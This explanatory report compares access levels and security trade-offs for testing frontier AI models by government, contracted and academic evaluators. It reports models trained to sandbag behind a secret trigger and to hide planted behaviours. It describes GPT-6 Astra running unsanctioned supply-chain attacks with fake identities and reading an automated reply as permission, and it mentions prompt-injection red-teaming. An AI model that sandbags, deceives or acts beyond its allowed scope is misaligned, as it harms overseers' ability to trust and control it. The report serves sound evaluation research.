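# Who should examine frontier AI models: cleared government evaluators or a wide academic community

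## Who examines frontier models, and with what access?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their frontier models before release to learn, for example, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Governments, specialist testing organisations and academics also examine the models, because a company can't be relied on as the only judge of the dangers of a product it sells. How much these outsiders can find depends largely on the access the developer gives them.

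A developer with an unreleased model and a few weeks for outside testing can show it to two government teams of cleared evaluators (testers with a security clearance or equivalent official vetting) or to two hundred researchers at universities, charities and newspapers. For the government teams, it can turn off the model's refusals and let them read everything the model writes while it reasons. The researchers will see roughly what a paying customer would see.

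The developer does not always decide alone who examines its models. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body, had typically tested such models before their public release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing *Politico*, reports that the White House asked both firms to keep these models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The US government had relented by October, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The British minister responsible said he was confident of future access, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

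### The four groups

Developers see more of their frontier models than outside examiners do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of a test the company ran before releasing the model in September 2026. OpenAI simulated the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company and looked for misconduct by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Outsiders do not ordinarily have these internal tasks to test on.

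The US government's evaluator is CAISSI, a small centre in the Commerce Department. It was founded as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took its current name in autumn 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently send it safeguards-off versions of their models, with refusals and misuse filters reduced or removed. The agreements of May 2026 also allow tests in classified settings, with specialists from other agencies taking part. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and all five major American developers had agreed to give it early access. AISI in London works under similar voluntary agreements. It was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian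 Express). A month earlier, however, it had disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

Contracted evaluators are private or non-profit organisations that test a model by agreement with its developer. METR measures how substantial a task an AI system can carry out by itself, Apollo Research looks for scheming (the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend), and Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams secure access to early checkpoints (versions of the model saved during its development) and let them apply their own methods. Access can also be more limited. METR once received an assurance that OpenAI's internal test results did not contradict METR's own, instead of the results themselves. Several organisations may test the same model; AISI and Apollo both tested Astra, according to Futurum Group's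 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

Outside researchers (academics, non-profit workers, journalists and independent experts) mostly work with the released product, which is enough for many purposes. According to NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US Commerce Department report, a researcher who wants to know whether a system produces unlawful discrimination may need only its inputs and outputs. But the public product has safeguards that can hide the model's full capabilities, and usage limits that can keep a tester from collecting enough answers for a statistically reliable result.

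### Three levels of access

Testers commonly classify access by how much of the model they can see or change. With black-box access they see only outputs, with grey-box access they see or change some of the internals, and with white-box access they see everything. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) base three access levels on this scale and add how much information about the model and how much time testers get at each level.

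At Access Level 1, testers have black-box access and basic information about the model. They can ask a version with its safeguards turned off a dangerous question and read the full record of its reasoning. If the answer is wrong, they may be able to tell from the record whether the model was unable to answer correctly or was holding back. They also receive the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a list of topics the developer kept out of the training data, and a description of the safeguards.

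Access Level 2 adds grey-box tools. One is fine-tuning, further training of the model on the tester's own data, which can bring out an ability that safety training had suppressed. Another is a view of log-probabilities, the numerical weight that the model gives to each possible next piece of text. Their use is easy to show with a little arithmetic. Say a model gives a probability of 10 per cent to the right letter in a multiple-choice question on virology. A tester who can only ask must ask repeatedly and count. A hundred tries will yield about ten right answers, give or take three, because the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03. A tester with log-probabilities reads the 10 per cent off directly. (The saving shrinks with a model that reasons at length first, since the figure then depends on the reasoning that came before.)

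At Access Level 3, testers have white-box access. They can record the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network, and train a small detector on them to recognise when the model is deliberately underperforming. They can also alter the activations mid-task to see whether a capability appears that no prompt had drawn out. They have the developer's complete internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

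Charnock and colleagues suggest the first level for minor updates and low-risk models, the second for significant jumps in capability, and the third for step-changes or when the release decision depends on the result. They suggest at least 20 business days of access for the first two levels, a figure from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and longer for the third. In practice, external testers have had much less time, about a week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

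"Deep" access ordinarily means anything beyond the public product, so it includes some black-box access. Testing a version with safeguards off and full reasoning records is still black-box, because the tester sees only what goes in and what comes out. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their misuse filters, along with the filters' scores and known weaknesses, which puts the two government bodies at roughly the second level. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They worked from public documents, so evaluators may have more access under unpublished arrangements.

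### What a tester can touch

An access level combines several kinds of access, and two testers at the same level may have different kinds. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts access by the part of the system that the tester reaches. The paper, which the British defence think tank RUSI published with support from Google, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

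| Type of access | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Final answers, patterns of refusal | Raw reasoning records, scores for possible next words | Raw activations and outputs |
| Internals, to read | None | Some activations, limited facts about the architecture | All weights (the model's learned parameters), architecture and internal states |
| Internals, to change | None | Fine-tuning | Any part, including safety controls |
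| Configuration | Basic documentation, if the developer discloses it | System prompts, settings of the environment | Full deployment settings |
| Training and evaluation data | Minimal documentation | Descriptions of the data, test results | The training data itself, threat models |
| Tools and surroundings | Basic interface, input and output filters | Code execution, wider interface access | Full network configuration |
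| Computing infrastructure | None | Server configuration | Hardware and network specifications |

Hurel and colleagues took their three access levels from Charnock and colleagues, but their table puts raw reasoning records and system prompts in Level 2, while the original scheme puts them in Level 1. If a developer says only that outsiders had "Level 1 access", readers cannot tell whether those outsiders could read the model's reasoning, so a list of the items they could access would be more useful.

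A tester also cannot always make up for lacking one kind of access by having another. For example, Charnock and colleagues write that a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for a tester who has the entire training set.

### Four kinds of test

How much access a tester needs depends on the question, and Hurel and colleagues distinguish four.

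Dangerous capability tests measure whether a model could enable large-scale harm if nothing restrained it. One example is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which was among the outside assessments of GPT-5. Much of the work is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers want the safeguards off because a refusal reveals little about ability.

Propensity tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. To test Astra, OpenAI took very hard hacking exercises, in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string, and planted a second string in the test infrastructure that an honest solver would leave alone. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted string in 55.4 per cent of cases at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary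 in other settings.

In a test of safeguards, the protections stay on and the tester tries to defeat them. The testing company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks on Astra that hid hostile instructions in material the model was handling for a user. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5 per cent against Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has similarly tested the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, under what OpenAI describes as an ongoing collaboration not tied to a particular launch.

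Human uplift tests measure how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task in real life. Usually, one group of volunteers works with the model and a comparable group works without it. The scarce resource is people and weeks of their time, so even a tester with complete access to the model's weights cannot run such a test without volunteers.

### Cleared, independent, expert

The word "trusted" covers three separate properties of a tester, though people debating who should do this testing tend to treat trusted testers as a single group. Clearance means that a state has vetted the tester to handle secrets. Independence means that the tester can report an unwelcome result without losing their job, contract or access. Expertise is the skill to run the tests well, especially elicitation.

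The experience that qualifies someone to examine frontier models can also put their independence in question. In April 2026 the US government made Collin Burns director of CAISI and pushed him out four days later. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies whose models the centre examines. He had given up shares in Anthropic to take the post, but White House officials were still uneasy about his ties to the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

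The centre's staff can take part in classified work and still answer to someone with a stake in the findings. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that findings could be altered or muted, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre prominence and money. A contracted evaluator may be highly skilled but lack clearance, and it needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. A tenured professor is often the most independent but may never have seen an unreleased model.

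### Few examiners or many

How much access examiners get and how many examiners there are are separate choices. A developer can limit a single contractor to a chat window, or it can give a large group grey-box tools through an interface that keeps the weights on its own servers. There is still a trade-off, because each additional person with deep access adds security risk and takes up the developer's staff time.

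Those who favour a few cleared teams argue that a tester who beats a safeguard then knows the method, and that one who has a version without safeguards has access to what they are meant to withhold. Some judgements also need classified knowledge, because whether an answer about a weapon is dangerous can depend on facts that a government will not release. One respondent to the inquiry behind NTIA's report argued that auditors should be able to simulate an attacker who has stolen the model, and hardly anyone would give two hundred people that much access. On this view, adding more testers does not make up for limited access, because people using only the public product will miss a capability that appears only after fine-tuning, however many of them there are.

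Supporters of wide academic access argue that a model has too many possible inputs for any team to cover. What testers find depends on the methods they try, so people with different training and concerns will look in different places. They can also check each other's work in the open. The work of two official teams is easy to interrupt. A White House request was reportedly enough to keep AISI from new models in September 2026, and the American centre has stopped publishing its research. Hurel and colleagues, who want secure access and do not object to vetting, repeat a warning from earlier work that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

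## What does deep access reveal that ordinary access misses?

The case for a few well-placed examiners depends on deep access revealing things that ordinary access misses. When a model's safeguards hide a capability, arithmetic is enough to show that deep access can reveal it. It is harder to settle whether deep access also helps testers find what the model itself conceals. Researchers have tried to find out by planting problems in models and giving testers different tools to look for them.

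### How refusals hide a capability

Suppose a model can complete 60 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks but refuses 80 per cent of requests, whatever the task. In the public version, it attempts one task in five and succeeds at 60 per cent of those, so a tester measures a score of 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 per cent. If the threshold for a dangerous model is 50 per cent, this tester concludes that the model is not dangerous. A tester with the refusals turned off measures 60 per cent and concludes that it is. The first result is a false negative because the refusals hid a dangerous capability that the model has.

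A bigger test would only make the tester more certain of the wrong number. With 100 tasks the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100), or about 3 percentage points, and with 10,000 tasks it is about 0.3 percentage points.

Even with the public version, a tester can better estimate a model's ability by counting only the tasks it attempts. If the model attempts 20 of 100 tasks and succeeds at 12, this gives a score of 60 per cent rather than 12. But the method works only if the refused tasks are much like the attempted ones, and a real model is more likely to refuse the most dangerous requests. The tester can also give the model each task several times. If each refusal is independent of the last, asking nine times gives an 87 per cent chance that the model attempts a given task at least once, and the score across all 100 tasks rises from 12 to 52 per cent. The score stays at 12 per cent if the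 model refuses the same tasks every time.

The 12 per cent figure is a fair estimate of what an ordinary user would get, but a poor guide to what someone could get after finding a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals) or stealing the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer who reports results only with the safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody breaks them.

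### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the general case for deeper access. When it was published, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models worked mainly from inputs and outputs. The paper's central argument is that a tester can prove a model has a flaw by finding one input that triggers it, but no finite number of good answers proves that no such input exists. The result therefore depends on which inputs the tester thinks to try.

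A black-box tester also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a dangerous request produces a harmless reply, the tester cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked its answer. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access lets a tester use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. A search that follows gradients towards a bad output is much more efficient than trial and error. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of search on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones.

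Looking inside a model can also provide evidence that a flaw is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. A black-box tester can only look for pandering in conversations, while a white-box tester can check whether a classifier can tell conservative users from liberal ones using the model's internal numbers. If it cannot, the model is unlikely to be treating the two groups differently.

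Some of the strongest evidence for gradient attacks came from image models, where pixel values vary smoothly. Gradients are harder to use on text because it comes in separate units. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that handwritten prompts are among the most effective attacks. They also say that thoroughly understanding the computations inside a large model is an open problem.

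Some algorithm auditors did not accept the argument. In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a commercial auditor called the paper the result of academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum that any informative audit needs. It argues that black-box testing shows how a system behaves in practice, works on models of any design, and carries less risk than stronger access.

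These are good reasons when the question is how a product treats its users. But ordinary use does not show what a model could do after somebody removes its safeguards.

Charnock and colleagues apply the argument to tests for dangerous capabilities and add that testers can miss a capability because they lack information or time. A tester who knows how much of the training data concerned dual-use subjects (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) can work out where to look. The developer's own test results show which areas it has already covered and which it may have overlooked.

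With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests but lack the time to design new ones, build the software a model needs to perform well, or repeat a test that failed. A tester who cannot rerun a surprising result may also report a capability that isn't there. During a longer test, however, the developer may change the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators saw. These points come from reasoning about how tests work, and Charnock and colleagues did not measure how many capabilities a shallow or hurried test misses.

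### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers need a model with a hidden fault they already know about to measure what extra access adds. In an auditing game, they train a fault into a model and ask testers who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring system to get high scores. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The result shows that auditors can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to establish which tools made the difference.

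AISI's testers did much worse in a game about sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which the red team had added to attract suspicion.

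To make the underperformance believable, the red team trained Cedar and Oak to imitate a weaker model. Cedar's mistakes therefore looked like ordinary ones. In one test question, it had to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones and four chairs. It answered 8, having counted the trombones as one instrument and the chairs as another. With the trigger in place, it correctly answered 11.

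The second team, the testers, had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes (small detectors that read a model's activations), but they could not train the models. They judged one of the five models correctly, and were more than 90 per cent sure that each of the three honest models was sandbagging. They wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

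The testers already had some white-box access in this phase, but they still failed. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models across many tests, which made them more effective than any black-box method. But the probes also reacted to the double negatives, and the testers did not trust them enough to act on the results.

In the second phase the testers had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question raised its scores sharply, and the testers' confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 per cent. They still judged only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than chance. The same training improved some of the honest models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The testers also ran out of time before they could try the training on the hacking exercises where Oak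 was holding back. Taylor and colleagues later found that one correct example also restored Oak's full performance.

For someone testing dangerous capabilities, how much a model can do matters more than a poor score. The tester does not have to settle whether the model was hiding anything. In both cases where a model was underperforming, fine-tuning it on one correct example showed how much it could do.

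However, training the models on examples from other kinds of task did not work, and neither did training them not to refuse. A tester therefore needs at least one correct answer to the kind of question being asked, and a specialist may have to write it if the question is about weapons. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model trained to sandbag in response to a trigger may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags without such training. They had only one team of testers and built both sandbagging models from the same original model.

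People who have played an auditing game know the answer, so they cannot play it again with different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human testers with an AI agent, which could start afresh each time. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, then trained it not to confess. The agent investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

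| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Control over the raw text going into the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same control, with a second AI model writing varied prompts that the target continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| The same, with the target writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The same, with the first words of the target's answer already written | 51.6% |
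| A tool that alters activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four points on models given the more effective training against confession.

One version was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user raised specific legislation. The agent identified this in one run of 16 with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder (a white-box tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics), and in 15 with either of two black-box tools. Another version gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent discover this, but it did so in 15 runs of 16 with a black-box tool.

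This counts against the view that a tester who sees more will find more, but it does not show that the public product is enough. The three successful tools work without a view of the internals, but they require control over the exact text that enters the model, which an ordinary chat window does not offer. A tester with black-box access, as described earlier, could therefore still lack the best tools in the experiment.

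The agent may also have used its tools poorly. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the target continue plain text without help from a second model, it never tried this. The raw readings from the white-box tools were too long and noisy for the agent to use directly, and a skilled person might get more out of them. But Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours with narrow extra training, which tends to leave readable traces inside a model, so the test may have been easier for white-box tools than auditing a frontier model would be. On the group of models that was hardest to audit, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

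### GPT-6 Astra with its filters off

The models in these games are well behind the frontier. AISI published results for a current model on 28 September 2026, listed among its work as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. It had tested Astra before release with the cyber classifiers switched off. These filters detect and block attempts to use the model for hacking. AISI had earlier tested GPT-5.6 Sol the same way, which OpenAI said was "to measure underlying capability".

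The September test measured how often models carried out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people's systems rely on. The attacks were simulated, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack.

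Somebody testing the public version would probably have seen little of this, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block it. These safeguards combine the model's own refusals with classifiers and later checks for misuse. A tester who is stopped by one learns that it worked that time, but not what the model would have done next.

AISI also read Astra's written reasoning. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval even though it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An evaluator who saw only Astra's actions could have mistaken the same attack for a misunderstanding.

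The two percentages come from two models tested under the same kind of access, so they do not measure how much that access revealed. AISI also says the models may have behaved differently because they detected signs of a simulation.

OpenAI has more access to its models than anyone, yet its test with a planted string had ranked these two models in the opposite order, with Astra better behaved. The tests put the models in different situations, so both results can be right. AISI needed deep access to see the supply-chain attacks, but it also needed a scenario in which they would occur. Help Net Security reports that AISI found information from past incidents valuable for this kind of assessment, and said that detecting failures not seen in earlier models remains an open problem.

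Even with safeguards off, a test may not show everything a model can do. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, and said afterwards that the models were probably more capable than its test had shown.

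Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. AISI has found more generally that raising an agent's computing limit changes the capability a test measures.

A deep test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in practice. The Zero Energy network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

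GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, which many university departments could afford, but they would still lack the unguarded model and the network to test it on. AISI spent five months building that network with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security design.

### Which depth matters, and who can have it

Turning the safeguards off has the strongest support for measuring dangerous capabilities, because refusals can lower a model's score on tasks it is able to do. A test with the filters on therefore measures the filters as well as the model. There is good evidence from AISI's game that fine-tuning helps, though this was only one experiment with small models. Control over the raw text helped in *AuditBench* when a second model wrote the prompts.

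The evidence for looking at activations is mixed so far but may improve as testers learn to use the tools. Reasoning records helped to explain Astra's behaviour, but they don't help when a model underperforms without reasoning about it. After its own tests of Astra, OpenAI stressed the need for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

A developer can offer the three best-supported kinds of access while keeping the model on its own servers. Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI already let outsiders fine-tune GPT-3.5 this way.

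The tester also does not have to work for a government. METR, a contracted evaluator, has had access to reasoning records, and Apollo Research evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same short timetable as AISI, as Charnock and colleagues report. Irregular, a private company, ran its own hacking tests on Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63 per cent on its easy challenges, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

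Academics can practise white-box methods on models with public weights, as members of the University of Freiburg did for *AuditBench*. Academics need the developer's permission to use these methods on a closed frontier model, and so does AISI under the current voluntary agreements.

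## Why does security favour a few vetted bodies?

A developer has two security reasons to give deep access only to a few vetted bodies. Each new holder could have its access stolen or leak it by mistake, so limiting the number of examiners limits the risk. Some tests also require secret knowledge of weapons or hacking operations, so only people with a security clearance may run them.

### How access gets out

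In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to eight large companies and about 40 other organisations to help them secure their own systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports, following Bloomberg, that members of a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used this person's credentials and details from a data breach at another company to locate the model. They then used it regularly, reportedly avoiding hacking so that they would not be detected.

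The story comes from one unnamed source, backed by screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the security executive David Lindner thought a leak "was bound to happen". He said that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access, and that each addition to the group made a leak more likely.

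The forum members could use Mythos, but nothing in these reports suggests that they obtained its weights. Meta did lose control of a model's weights in 2023, after sending LLaMA to approved outside researchers. Somebody put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

Hurel and colleagues include the LLaMA case in a list of seven security risks that come with outside access. They also rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk, in what they call an Access–Risk Matrix. These are the ratings for three kinds of access:

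| Risk | What happens | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Somebody gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by training another model on the answers | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Somebody learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one | Low | Medium | Not rated |
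| Model manipulation | Somebody alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Somebody gets round the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive information gets out by mistake | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Somebody steals a tester's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the agreed period and somebody exploits it | Medium | Not rated | High |

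They treat weaponisation, using the model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the other seven. They rate it medium for the first two kinds of access and high for changing the internals.

A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that the attack is common or that one more tester makes it much more likely. For instance, querying has a high rating for jailbreaks, but every paying customer can already try to jailbreak a released model, so giving an academic an ordinary account adds almost nothing to that risk.

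Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect to revise them. Their Google-supported study covered evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government evaluators, so it does not show that government bodies are safer. They also do not want to exclude outsiders, and their first recommendation is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

### The arithmetic of adding holders

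Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of a model's weights has a 1 per cent chance of a serious leak each year, independently of the others. With n holders, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 2 per cent for two holders, 39 per cent for fifty and 87 per cent for two hundred.

A developer cannot undo even one leak of a model's weights. A thief who has a copy can run the model on other computers and train away its refusals.

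Better security can make up for having more holders, but it has to be much better. For fifty holders to be as safe as two, each would need a yearly breach risk of about 0.04 per cent, 25 times lower than if there were only two. Hurel and colleagues list measures that could help, such as test environments from which nobody can export data, hardware security keys, logs of every session and logins that expire automatically. A university department that kept the weights on its own machines would probably struggle to cut its risk that far. This would be easier if the weights stayed on the developer's servers and the department only had a login.

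A leaked login does less damage than stolen weights because the developer can cancel it. One way to compare them is by the expected days of unauthorised use resulting from each year's leaks. If two people hold the weights and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a year, they produce 0.02 leaks a year on average. If a stolen copy stays useful for two years, the result is 0.02 × 730, or about 15 days. Fifty people with logins, each with the same 1 per cent chance, produce 0.5 leaks a year. If the developer cancels a leaked login after a week, the result is 0.5 × 7, or 3.5 days, so by this measure the fifty are safer than the two.

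This depends on how quickly the developer notices. If the developer takes two months, the fifty logins produce 30 days of unauthorised use, and the two copies of the weights are the smaller risk. The Mythos group reportedly still had access when the story broke later in the launch month. Logins may also leak more often than weights, because someone can paste a login into the wrong file without noticing.

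Some days of stolen access also do more harm than others. Someone who steals a login to a version of the model without safeguards can get dangerous help from the first minute, and keeps the answers after the developer cancels the login.

### When holders fail together

The calculation for fifty holders assumed that they fail independently, but many of them may use the same remote-access software or cloud supplier. In the extreme case, the only danger is a flaw in one product that they all use. If there is a 1 per cent chance of somebody exploiting that flaw in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is 1 per cent whether there are two holders or fifty.

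The true risk probably lies in between. If each holder has a 0.5 per cent risk from a flaw they all share and another 0.5 per cent from its own mistakes, the chance of at least one leak is about 1.5 per cent with two holders and 23 per cent with fifty. A large group still looks much riskier than a small one, but less so than the simple formula suggests. If the shared flaw causes a leak, however, the developer may have to find and cancel fifty compromised logins at once.

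Holders also differ in how careful they are. If one holder has a 20 per cent chance of a leak, the overall chance is at least 20 per cent, however careful the others are. A developer that gives access to fifty well-run groups could be safer than one that gives access to two and misjudges one of them. This is a reason to check the security of every holder, including official ones.

### Governments leak too

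On 13 July 2025 Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, published code on the public site GitHub that contained a private key to the models of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the key gave access to at least 52 models, including one that xAI had created four days earlier. Elez removed the code after a security consultant emailed him, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published the story the next day.

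The case offers little evidence about how carefully CAISI or AISI handles access, because Elez was not a model evaluator and the key let people query the models without giving them the weights. But Elez had official access to sensitive databases at several departments, including Treasury and Homeland Security, and still made an elementary mistake. Vetting mainly checks whether people can be trusted with secrets, which doesn't guarantee that they will be careful.

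Information also leaks from developers, so keeping evaluators out would not make a model secure. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design their models. It also reports that Google described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with the second of five security levels set by the research organisation RAND. The fifth level is meant to stop the world's most capable attackers.

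Another weakness of government testing is that it gives one body, CAISI, access to the unreleased models of all five major American developers. If, as before, any holder has a 1 per cent chance of a leak each year, then having five separate bodies each test one developer's models creates a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one leak, and a typical leak exposes one developer. If a single body tests all five developers' models, the chance is 1 per cent, but a leak could expose all five. On average, both arrangements expose the same number of developers, 0.05 a year.

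That equality holds only if attackers try equally hard in both cases, and they have more reason to attack a single body with access to every laboratory's models. If their extra effort doubles that body's chance of a leak to 2 per cent, the single body is worse on average.

A body that tests safeguards keeps records of which attacks worked. Hurel and colleagues give test data and results a high rating for accidental exposure, partly because the findings themselves are sensitive. An attacker who stole one central tester's records would have a list of weak points for several companies at once, even without any model weights.

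An intruder also broke into a single online tool that the US cybersecurity agency CISA used to collect security plans from chemical plants. CISA reports that the intruder was in the tool from 23 to 26 January 2024 and may have had access to the plans and to assessments of the plants' vulnerabilities. It found no evidence that the intruder took any data. According to SecurityWeek, the attackers got in through a flaw in a commercial remote-access product, days after CISA had issued an alert about it.

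### Tests that need secret knowledge

Some tests require secret knowledge, which would be a reason to use cleared evaluators even if nothing ever leaked. To judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, a tester has to know whether it is correct. A physicist without a clearance may be unable to tell whether the design would work, and a weapons scientist who can tell cannot explain the judgement in public without giving away the secret.

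For this reason Anthropic went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024 its specialists began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive, so outside experts could not check them.

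The NNSA later shared part of what it knew through a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, kept at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff see it. Anthropic says it used the list to build a classifier to detect such conversations. On several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms, but in real use it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Testing the model and writing the list required cleared staff, but some of the later work did not.

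Hacking is a less clear case. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register (2026), requires US agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models. Secrecy has some advantages, since a published test could show attackers which techniques the agency worries about, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But much useful testing needs no secrets, as Irregular's hacking tests and SecureBio's virology test show.

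When a test does need secrets, the tester needs a clearance but does not have to be a government employee. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, suggests giving AI developers more access to the government's programmes for vetting staff. A government could also vet university researchers, who could then take part in secret tests but would be no freer than official testers to publish their findings.

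### What security does and does not rule out

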